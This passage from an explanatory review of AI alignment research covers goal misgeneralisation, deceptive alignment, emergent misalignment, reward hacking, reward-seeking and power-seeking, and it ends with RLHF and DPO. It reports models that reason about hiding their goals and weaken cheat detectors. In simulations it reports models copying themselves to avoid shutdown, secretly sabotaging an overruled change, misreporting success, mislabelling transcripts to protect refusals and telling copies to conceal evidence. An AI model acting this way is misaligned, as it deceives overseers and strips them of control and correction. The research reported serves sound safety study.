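Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and the agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 such levels. A script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, because the coin often lay in the way. The agent's small advantage may have come from dodging monsters better. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and jumped up and down there indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

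Testing on the training levels could not have revealed this. Let R be the reward for touching the coin, and R′ an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. In every training level,

R = R′,

because the coin is at the end. An agent that pursues the coin and an agent that pursues the right-hand end therefore get the same score, and they would still get the same score on a million new levels from the same generator. To tell them apart, a developer has to move the coin, and she will do that only if she suspects that the agent might be following its position.

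When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test. If an agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it on half of those levels, it loses reward on only 1% of all levels, but it can learn from that small loss. Without the random placement, ignoring the coin lost it no reward. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

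Armstrong and colleagues tried another remedy, their own company's algorithm. It examined 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and produced two guesses about the goal. A person could then choose between two pictures, one for each guess. That single choice supplied information that was missing from 100,000 levels. After more practice with the right guess, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, which is still far from perfect.

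In other cases, the training doesn't determine which behaviour is right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether its designers cared about the colour or the shape.

### Inner, outer and deceptive alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms for this division. *Outer alignment* is the match between the training objective and what the programmers intend. *Inner alignment* is the match between the training objective and the objective the trained system pursues. The Lego system described earlier failed at outer alignment, and the CoinRun agent failed at inner alignment in the loose sense that many researchers now use.

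Hubinger and colleagues use "inner alignment" more strictly, applying it only to a trained system that is itself an *optimiser*, meaning that it searches through possible plans or actions for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so; its designer did that. In machine learning, the training process does the searching, and the system it produces may or may not search too. If it does, they call it a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word for "below". Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate one. The CoinRun agent may have learned only a collection of habits that together move it to the right.

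*Deceptive alignment* is a special case in which a mesa-optimiser pursues the training objective only as a means to some other goal. Suppose developers reward a program that orders warehouse stock for keeping costs low, but it has acquired the goal of filling the shelves. If it can predict that over-ordering now will lead them to retrain it, the best way to fill the shelves in the long run is to order sensibly until training stops. It will earn a high reward throughout, and the reward will provide no signal for correcting its goal.

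A program can be deceptively aligned only if it has a goal that extends beyond its training, understands how training would change it, and has some expectation that it will get to pursue that goal later. Moving the coin exposed the CoinRun agent at once. A deceptively aligned program would be much harder to catch, because it would behave well on any test that it recognised as a test.

Researchers have repeatedly observed goal misgeneralisation in small agents. They have also observed language models reasoning about hiding their aims, though in experiments that made such reasoning more likely. It is still a hypothesis that ordinary training will produce a system with a lasting goal of its own, which it conceals until it is free to act.

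### Insecure code and hostile answers

Language models can learn far more from training than their developers meant to teach. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further, on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. All the examples were about programming. Yet when the researchers asked the new model a selection of unrelated questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it gave malicious advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

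Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from an older finding that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, because here nobody had requested anything harmful. Other teams have since found emergent misalignment in several model families and with several fine-tuning methods.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the code was just as insecure but the user had asked for it for a security class. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad misalignment largely disappeared in this control, so the bad code alone can't explain the hostile answers. The original examples fit two lessons, "write insecure code" and "harm the user when they won't notice", much as the training levels fit both "get the coin" and "go right". The second lesson didn't fit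 the control, because there the assistant was doing what the user wanted.

The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from text before it is trained as an assistant, and that fine-tuning on harmful examples brings out a bad one. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that pushed the model towards misalignment when researchers strengthened it. The pattern was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar work on four models that anyone can download. Strengthening individual patterns produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text linked to the patterns and found recurring stories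 about villains and domination.

Broad misalignment may instead be a by-product of training, because some of the changes to the network that help with the narrow task may also affect unrelated behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested both explanations. Fine-tuning normally gave a misalignment rate of 27.7%. Removing the bad-character pattern from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate to zero. Removing it from the changes to the network's weights instead left the rate at 26.6%, which counts against the by-product explanation. Adding the pattern to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

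They also found that spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects made the broad misalignment worse. This makes sense if the model is learning what kind of character to play, since someone who gives bad advice on code, medicine and money is less likely to just have a peculiar attitude to code. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment varies a good deal from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions will get misaligned answers.

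### From cheating to sabotage

Betley and colleagues wrote their bad examples on purpose, but in November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating. One cheat was to make the test program exit early and report success.

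The model learned to cheat, as expected, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked about its goals, it reasoned deceptively in about half of its answers, concluding privately that it should appear friendly and hide its real goals. When asked to help write a program to detect cheating, it tried to weaken the program 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Like the CoinRun training levels, the safety training covered only one kind of situation.

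MacDiarmid and colleagues explain the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour much as others explain the insecure-code result. In their account, the model had learned from human writing that cheating goes with other bad conduct, so rewarding the cheating strengthened the rest. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable, supports this explanation. It greatly reduced the other misbehaviour even though the model kept cheating. Permission also changed what the same act implied in the security-class control.

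*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced the finding in a simple training environment that anyone can use, with four or five runs for each condition, so the finding doesn't depend on Anthropic's private systems. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, and the increase was much smaller in models trained in a version without the loophole.

### Models that side with the grader

Training might also teach a model to pursue the reward itself. The *grader* is whatever process scores a model's work, and a *reward-seeking* model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In most training, it behaves the same as a model that tries to do what its developers want, because that is usually what the grader rewards.

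Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes. They write thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts about what the grader likes and what somebody else likes, and train the model on them. One copy of the model learns, say, that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones. A second copy learns the reverse. If R(single | grader likes single) is how often the first copy uses single marks, the measure of reward-seeking is the gap

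R(single | grader likes single) − R(single | grader likes double).

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents need to make these preferences conflict because a model that learned only the grader's might treat them as the users' too. The documents also describe only preferences, never a model acting on them, so that the model has no example behavior to copy.

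The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so training had not just made the model more sensitive to preferences in general.

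Quotation marks are harmless, so a further experiment used honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then faced a task that it could finish only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the other way round. The model broke its promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
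|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they taught it to lie. The documents made a difference in the other condition, where believing that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the lying. The late version could evidently keep a promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it thought would score well. A second test, on falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

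Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one test of coding style, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents contained nothing about the cheats these models had practised, so the models seem to have learned something broader than those cheats.

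Højmark and colleagues summarise other evidence from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the task didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Anthropic also weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is better evidence than the internal signs alone because it suggests the model was using the representation.

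The o3 result comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks, and the versions concerned had no safety training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, whose makers publish versions from before and after this kind of training, but the effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking. However, Højmark and colleagues, who had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, warn that a null result on a new model could also mean that the documents didn't work.

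### Why reward-seeking might spread

More varied training helped the CoinRun agent, but it may not help here. Placing coins in different positions penalised an agent that only moved to the right. An agent that worked out what the grader rewarded would get the coin wherever it was, so moving the coin would not penalise it.

More varied training could even make the problem worse. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can win out even if it starts out very rare, as long as the training is diverse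 enough.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a model gets 1,000 rounds of training, split evenly among the kinds of task, and each round makes every habit that would have earned reward in it 2% stronger. A local trick works in only one kind of task. The habit of working out what the grader wants works in all of them, but starts out a million times weaker than each trick. With two kinds of task, each trick is strengthened in 500 rounds and ends up about 50 times as strong as the general habit. With ten kinds, each trick is strengthened in only 100 rounds, and the general habit ends up about 55 times as strong as any of them.

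Real training can't reinforce a habit that the model never tries, so a very rare one may never be reinforced. The calculation also applies to every skill that is useful everywhere, such as reading instructions carefully, and it doesn't show whether bad general habits will beat good ones. That depends on which habits the model starts with and which ones the graders accept.

Some evidence suggests that good habits can spread in the same way. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved a model's behaviour on a range of other tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on a small open model from OpenAI, including better behaviour on subjects the training didn't cover. They got much weaker results on other models, which they attributed partly to the quality of their training data and partly to newer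 models having less room to improve.

### Artificial set-ups

Researchers had to set up unusual conditions to produce many of these results. Nobody would normally fine-tune an assistant on thousands of examples of concealed security holes, and MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their model a guide to cheating before testing whether it would cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) criticises earlier demonstrations of reward hacking for typically relying on such interventions. These results therefore don't show how often the behaviour would arise in ordinary training. This limitation matters less when studying what happens after a model has learned to cheat, and models do learn to cheat without such help, as the coding agents did.

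*Shallow Beliefs* found that training on fake documents made models somewhat more misaligned before they had learned any cheating, mainly on a test of whether they would disrupt a monitor. Højmark and colleagues compared two copies of a model trained on opposite documents. This removes any effect that both copies share, but the documents could still have changed something else in the model.

Measured rates of emergent misalignment also depend on how answers are scored. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work from 2026 in which the rates shifted substantially when the same answers were scored by different judges or with different thresholds. The usual measure also doesn't distinguish a model that has become hostile from one that has become worse at everything. The paper's benchmark therefore scores eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and compares each harmful training set with a matched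 harmless one. A figure like Betley and colleagues' 20% applies to certain questions and a certain way of scoring, so it shouldn't be read as the share of all answers that would be hostile.

### Reading goals into behaviour

"Go right" is only one interpretation of what the CoinRun agent did, since it might have been heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the part of the system that estimated future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin's presence didn't noticeably change them. That part and the part that chose actions had learned different wrong goals, so no single goal describes the whole system.

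Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to decide whether a failed system has a goal at all. For a path τ, they compare

p_agent(τ) and p_device(τ),

the probability of that path if the system is aiming at some target, and its probability if the system is following a fixed rule without a target. A system has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and the first probability is higher. On scripted movements around a grid, the method gave a probability above 99.9% that a mover heading for the target's old location had a goal, and about 7% for a mover that wandered at random when it started from an unfamiliar place. It needs a list of possible goals and their likelihood in advance, though, and the sums soon become impossible for anything as complicated as a language model.

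Several motives can fit the same results from a language model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that caring about reward in particular is only one possibility, and that some similar motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For instance, a model that wanted its developers to release it would also try to please a grader. The o3 experiments can't separate these motives, and Højmark and colleagues say their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to protect some other goal. The second kind would be deceptively aligned, so the difference greatly affects what the model would do once nobody was grading it.

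Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suspects that the current vocabulary for describing language models is holding research back. He suggests talking about *cognitive patterns*, computations inside a model that influence its behavior and that training can strengthen or weaken. A model could then have a pattern for pleasing graders that is active in coding tasks but not in conversation. Højmark and colleagues similarly treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of task. On that view, a developer who finds no reward-seeking in a chatbot's conversations has learned little about how the same model will behave when it writes code.

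## Does misalignment become more dangerous as systems become more capable?

People often treat three claims about more capable systems as one: that they exploit flaws in their objectives more often, that each exploit does more harm, and that people find the problem harder to notice and correct. Some of these claims can be true when others are false. Suppose a company uses an AI agent for a million tasks a year. The agent exploits a flaw in 1% of them, staff catch nine in ten of these exploits, and each uncaught exploit costs £10, for a total of £10,000 a year. A better agent exploits flaws in only 0.1% of tasks. But the company trusts it with bigger jobs, so each uncaught exploit costs £1,000, and staff catch only half because the exploits are subtler. The yearly cost rises to £500,000, even though the agent exploits flaws a tenth as often.

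### From present failures to future ones

Dung argues from cases that existed in early 2023 that misalignment gets worse in all three ways. His cases are the boat-racing program and ChatGPT, which confidently gave false answers and which users could coax into offensive ones. His argument has seven steps:

1. Misalignment is hard to predict and sometimes hard to detect.
2. It is often hard to remedy.
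3. It occurs under several different training methods.
4. It tends to make a system less useful.
5. Some misalignment is the default result of machine learning, and developers remove it, if at all, by long trial and error.
6. As systems become more capable, their misalignment becomes harder to predict and detect, and they get better at finding exploits.
7. A system that outdid people at planning, persuasion or hacking could also resist correction, or behave well until it no longer needed to.

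He concludes that if people build such a system, aligning it may be very difficult and failure could be permanent.

The claim about training methods has held up best. The pneumonia detectors learned from labelled examples, and Robodebt involved no learning. The claim about prediction also looks sound, since OpenAI found the cause of the goblins only after they had appeared in several models. The evidence on remedies is more mixed. A new label removed most of the hospital software's bias, and moving the coin in a few training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent, but in both cases the hard part was discovering that something was wrong.

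Dung chose his two cases because they were failures, so they can't show that failure is the default. He accepts that other cases may have different features.

Dung also gives two reasons for optimism. Companies have less reason to release a system that misbehaves, and a more capable model may learn more accurately from human feedback. Some of ChatGPT's falsehoods came from its training to predict text, and better learning from feedback might have overridden them. But the first reason fails if a system only appears to behave well, because it would look both useful and safe.

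### How often capable systems exploit flaws

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the first claim by giving agents of different sizes the same flawed rewards. They wrote nine such rewards for simulations of road traffic, Covid policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, and compared each with the reward they intended. For five of the nine, larger agents scored lower on the intended reward. In four of those five, the intended reward fell suddenly once the agent passed a certain size.

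In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. It was meant to keep journeys short, but the flawed reward used in training favoured a high average speed. Small agents learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop on the slip road so that cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down.

An example with invented numbers shows why this scores well. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it joins, all 21 travel at 50 miles an hour. If it stays stopped, the other 20 travel at 60, and the average speed across all 21 rises to 57. Over ten miles, the 20 drivers save two minutes each, or 40 minutes in total, so the average journey takes longer if the stopped car, which may never arrive, is delayed by more than 40 minutes.

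Someone who tested only the small agents would have thought the reward was sound, and extrapolating from those results would not have predicted the drop. Most of the flawed rewards were also plausible. In most of the settings, they still rose and fell with the intended rewards for the trained agents.

The insulin case is less convincing as an example of misalignment. The larger agents lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their intended reward was based on the cost to a poorer patient, but many patients would prefer the larger agent. Four of the nine flawed rewards did no damage as agents grew. In one version of the Atari game, bigger agents flew better and scored higher on both the flawed and the intended reward.

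These agents had no information about what people wanted beyond the reward, but language models have a good deal, so greater capability could make them either better at cheating or better at recognizing what a task is for. Rogero's September 2026 review of reward hacking calls the evidence on this mixed. The studies it covers have different results partly because they count different things.

Two of the studies found that more capable models cheated more, each with an exception. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* examined coding tests built from real bugs that programmers had already fixed. To measure cheating, Cursor, the company that ran the study, blocked the agents' access to the fixes and recorded how many percentage points their scores fell. On one test, at the highest effort setting, the fall was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for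 Opus 4.8. For two successive GPT models it was 3.8 and then 3.4. On a second test, Cursor's own model lost the most, 20.7 points against 14.1 for Opus 4.8, although it was the weaker of the two. The measure may overstate cheating, because the block removed most of the internet, including some legitimate help.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the best performer, cheated on 76% of one set of realistic software tasks, though on only 2.9% of a set of short programming problems. Claude was an exception here, as its rate fell from 70% for Sonnet 3.7 to 48% for the newer Sonnet 4. The wording of the instructions also had a large effect on another set of short problems, where GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions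 and 1% under strict ones that told it to stop and report a faulty test.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. Agents were asked to build whole programs, such as a database, and could see tests of each feature. Hidden tests then used several features at once. Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between their two scores was smaller.

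That gap can reflect either cheating or poor work. One agent clearly cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up memorised answers to the visible tests, but another might honestly fail to make its features work together and have the same gap. The result may therefore mainly show that stronger models are better at programming. The largest gaps also grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the program, so if people respond to a stronger model by giving it longer jobs, they could lose much of the improvement.

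*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave AI agents tasks they could solve honestly or by taking shortcuts. Across 13 models, the rate of shortcut-taking ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's basic design and early training but had much less reinforcement learning afterwards, took shortcuts 0.6% of the time. So how developers train a model can matter far more than its general ability. Models with rates near zero took more shortcuts on harder versions of the tasks, so their good behaviour may depend partly on the honest solution being manageable.

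A model clearly needs some capability to hack its reward. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to use reinforcement learning to teach small open models to hack. The models learned very slowly or not at all unless the researchers told them to look for exploits. Above that level, cheating does not rise steadily with capability. The newest OpenAI models cheated least in Gray Swan's December comparison, although reasoning training had made earlier models cheat more. A more capable model has more exploits to choose from, but its training largely determines whether it uses them.

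### What each exploit can cost

The harm a misaligned system does depends less on its intelligence than on what people let it do. The hospital software could only produce a number, but tools like it scored millions of people. A much more intelligent program with one user and no access to anything else would have done less damage.

In practice, though, the more capable a system is, the more access people give it. *Your AIs don't do what you want*, which collected more than 3,000 examples of reward hacking in ordinary use, puts the worst losses at thousands of dollars. It argues that the losses are small only because the jobs are small. It cites a forecast by Gartner, a research firm, that 40% of business applications would include AI agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5% a year earlier.

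Agents at AI companies often have more access than most agents do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an investigation of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The investigation concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. This is a judgment about what could happen and does not mean that one was running. A pricing program has no comparable way to extend its reach, so it can do harm only through prices, however badly its objective is written.

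### Whether people would notice

Exploits can hide how capable a system is. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that it completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

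METR still found the result somewhat reassuring, because the misbehaviour was obvious and OpenAI had caught and reported incidents of its own. METR says it might become more worried if a later model showed far less misbehaviour, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. In some of the reported incidents, Sol told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

This reasoning is uncomfortable because both frequent and rare cheating can count as bad news. It makes sense only if testers have another way to tell a well-behaved model from a careful one. A model's comments about being tested may not be enough to distinguish them. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo Research found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may just have stopped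 mentioning them.

The evidence is firmer that exploits are harder to catch in complicated work. When Zhong and colleagues used language models to look for cheating, the models caught 86–89% of it on short programming problems but only 42–65% on larger software tasks. Pan and colleagues tried to spot bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Every detector did little better than chance, or worse, in at least one setting.

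### Power as a means to other ends

Poor detection would matter less if people could always correct a system once they found the fault. Dung doubts this because of *instrumental convergence*, the claim that some means are useful for so many goals that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. Nick Bostrom gave a well-known statement of it in 2012. A program for curing cancer and one for winning at chess would both do worse if switched off, and more resources could help either. A system might therefore resist shutdown even though its objective doesn't include survival.

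Thorstad distinguishes three claims about power-seeking: power might be useful for many goals, agents might pursue it, or they might pursue it so far that people permanently lose control of the world. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but he thinks its defenders mostly argue for the first. For example, money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

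Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the idea on a mathematical footing in 2021. They define the power an agent has in a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the discounted reward that the best policy would earn starting from s. They subtract R(s), the reward for s itself, because power concerns the future. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The factor in front keeps the result finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1. They prove, roughly, that states with more options give at least as much power as states with fewer, under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes.

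Suppose an agent can end up shut down or in one of nine other lasting states, and we randomly assign a different reward to each of the ten. Shutdown gets the highest reward one time in ten. The other nine times, an agent that gives enough weight to future rewards should avoid shutdown.

Thorstad replies that this kind of counting would also support absurd conclusions. Suppose the shutdown state were replaced with 91 harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Now 91 of the 100 possible endings would involve sheep, so by the same reasoning most agents would count sheep for ever, and engineers would have an easy way to make AI safe. If a sensible agent would see that all the sheep states are much alike, then we can infer little from the number of states about what it will do, and that applies to shutdown too. There are also many more ways to hurt an old lady than to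 help her across the road, but that doesn't make most people likely to hurt her, and training doesn't assign rewards at random either.

Thorstad also doubts that misalignment would lead to catastrophe. For that to happen, a system would have to give far too little weight to people losing control, and the failures he reviews are much less serious. In one, an agent was penalised for every dry tomato plant it could see, so it put a bucket over its head.

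His objections damage the proof, but they don't show that advanced systems will be safe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and they took control of other people's computers to do so. This is modest evidence that agents actually pursue power, in the sense of access they were not given, beyond the argument that power would be useful to them, though what they did falls far short of an attempt to gain permanent control.

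### Simulations in the summer of 2026

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Anthropic and other groups, looked for misbehaviour of this kind in simulated workplaces. It tested 14 models from six developers. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was instructed to accept shutdown gracefully. When its operator asked it to wind up its work, it copied its memory files to a public site. When the operator told it to remove them, it made a secret copy.

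Three other scenarios allow some comparison between models:

- **Sabotage.** A model worked at an AI company that planned to alter another model in a way it had objected to. Its managers had overruled it. In one run Gemini 3.1 Pro swapped a data file for zeros, so that the alteration did nothing, and then reported success. It admitted this only under direct questioning.
- **Fraud.** The founder of a failing company asked for help hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from investors.
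- **Labelling.** A model had to say whether another model had obeyed its operator. It had refused, for ethical reasons, so the right answer was "non-compliant". But the instructions said that developers would use transcripts with that label to train such refusals away.

| Model | Secret sabotage | Open interference | Tampering with records | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1.1% |
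| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 12.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 74.4% |

No model did well at everything, and newer models were not reliably better. The three Claude models tampered with records less with each version, but their labelling did not improve.

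The labelling result is the most carefully tested. When Lynch and colleagues changed the instructions so that "compliant" transcripts would be the ones trained away, Opus 4.8's wrong labels fell from 74.4% to 3.3% on the same transcripts. The stated consequence was evidently affecting its answers. A stricter definition of compliance also greatly reduced wrong labels, though several Claude models then often refused to give any label. This matters because if one model sabotages a project on principle and the model checking its work shares that principle, the people relying on the check may never find out.

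However, the table can't be used to rank the models. Lynch and colleagues went looking for failures and adjusted their scenarios until they found some, often with particular models in mind. They worked on the sabotage scenario mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and the labelling transcripts all showed a Claude model refusing for reasons that other Claude models may share. Twenty runs is also a small sample, so a result of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%.

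Simulations also don't show how a model would behave at a real company. In 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. Recognising a test can make a model behave better. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its rate of blackmail in an older simulation rose from zero to about 7%.

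### Three views of narrow failures

Dung treats the boat and the chatbot as early cases of the problem that a far more capable system would pose. The best reason to agree is that the same mechanism can produce worse results as capability increases. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, a flawed reward led a small agent to merge politely, but the same reward led a larger agent to leave a car stranded. However, narrow systems provide little evidence about the last step of Dung's argument. The boat could not recognise that anyone was testing it or hide its goal, so fixing it did not show how to correct a system that could.

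Christiano argued in a 2022 post that alignment research should be kept distinct from its near-term applications. He cares about alignment mainly because he thinks its absence could lead to an irreversible catastrophe. He expects people with very different politics to agree on avoiding that, though they disagree about what a chatbot should refuse to say. If companies use alignment techniques to make their products extremely inoffensive, people who dislike the products may turn against the research. His argument concerns the purpose of the research and public support for it, so it is compatible with studying current models to learn how misalignment works. It also fits his narrow definition of alignment, which leaves the choice of values to somebody else. But this focus leaves out hospital patients or welfare claimants harmed by a bad objective, even though the technical fault may be much the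 same.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually as people learned to use them, and reject the idea that it needs a separate theory of catastrophe. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them as fast as possible would fail long before anyone put it in charge of something important. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem and recommend familiar precautions such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and giving each system only the access it needs.

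Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits the history of narrow systems well. The hospital software needed an audit, and Robodebt needed officials who obeyed the law. Neither needed a theory of superintelligence. The argument is weaker where it relies on systems performing safely in minor jobs before they get important ones, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test can pass without being safe. The Hugging Face attack also happened during a test, before anybody had given the agents an important job. Still, the agents got out because the barriers around them failed, and stronger barriers are the sort of ordinary precaution that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

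## Can machines be taught what people want?

Barriers can stop a system from doing damage, but they don't change its goal. Much alignment research aims to improve the goal itself without anyone having to write it out in full. Developers can have people compare a system's answers, have the system infer people's goals from their behaviour, or train it on written principles.

### Learning from comparisons

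It is hard to write a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, but most people can watch two attempts and pick the better one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Christiano and colleagues, describes how to train a reward model on a limited number of these comparisons. The model then scores the system's practice, which may take thousands of hours and would cost far too much to pay people to judge in full. OpenAI later used this method to make its language model GPT-3 better at following instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

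The method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, divide it into three steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on high-quality examples of the work they want, such as good answers to questions.
2. The model writes pairs of answers, people choose the better answer in each pair, and developers train a reward model on those choices.
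3. Developers train the language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying from the model they started with.

A choice between two answers isn't a score, so developers need a rule that connects the two. A popular one is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the probability that a person chooses A is

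e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1. Since e² is about 7.39 and e is about 2.72, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 7.39/10.11, or 73%. Rewards of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because the probability depends only on the gap between the rewards. If people choose A 90% of the time, training will widen the gap to about 2.2, where the formula gives 90%.

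The reinforcement learning then tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL

Here KL is the KL divergence between the language model and its starting point, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalised. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those that people compared, so the penalty keeps the language model's answers close to them. It also discourages the model from giving one high-scoring answer every time. The penalty partly protects against over-optimising the reward model, though in Gao and colleagues' experiments it helped little more than stopping training early would have.

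### Dropping the reward model

RLHF is complicated and often unstable, since developers have to train several models and keep generating new answers along the way. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It starts from a known result about that objective. For any reward r, the best possible policy is

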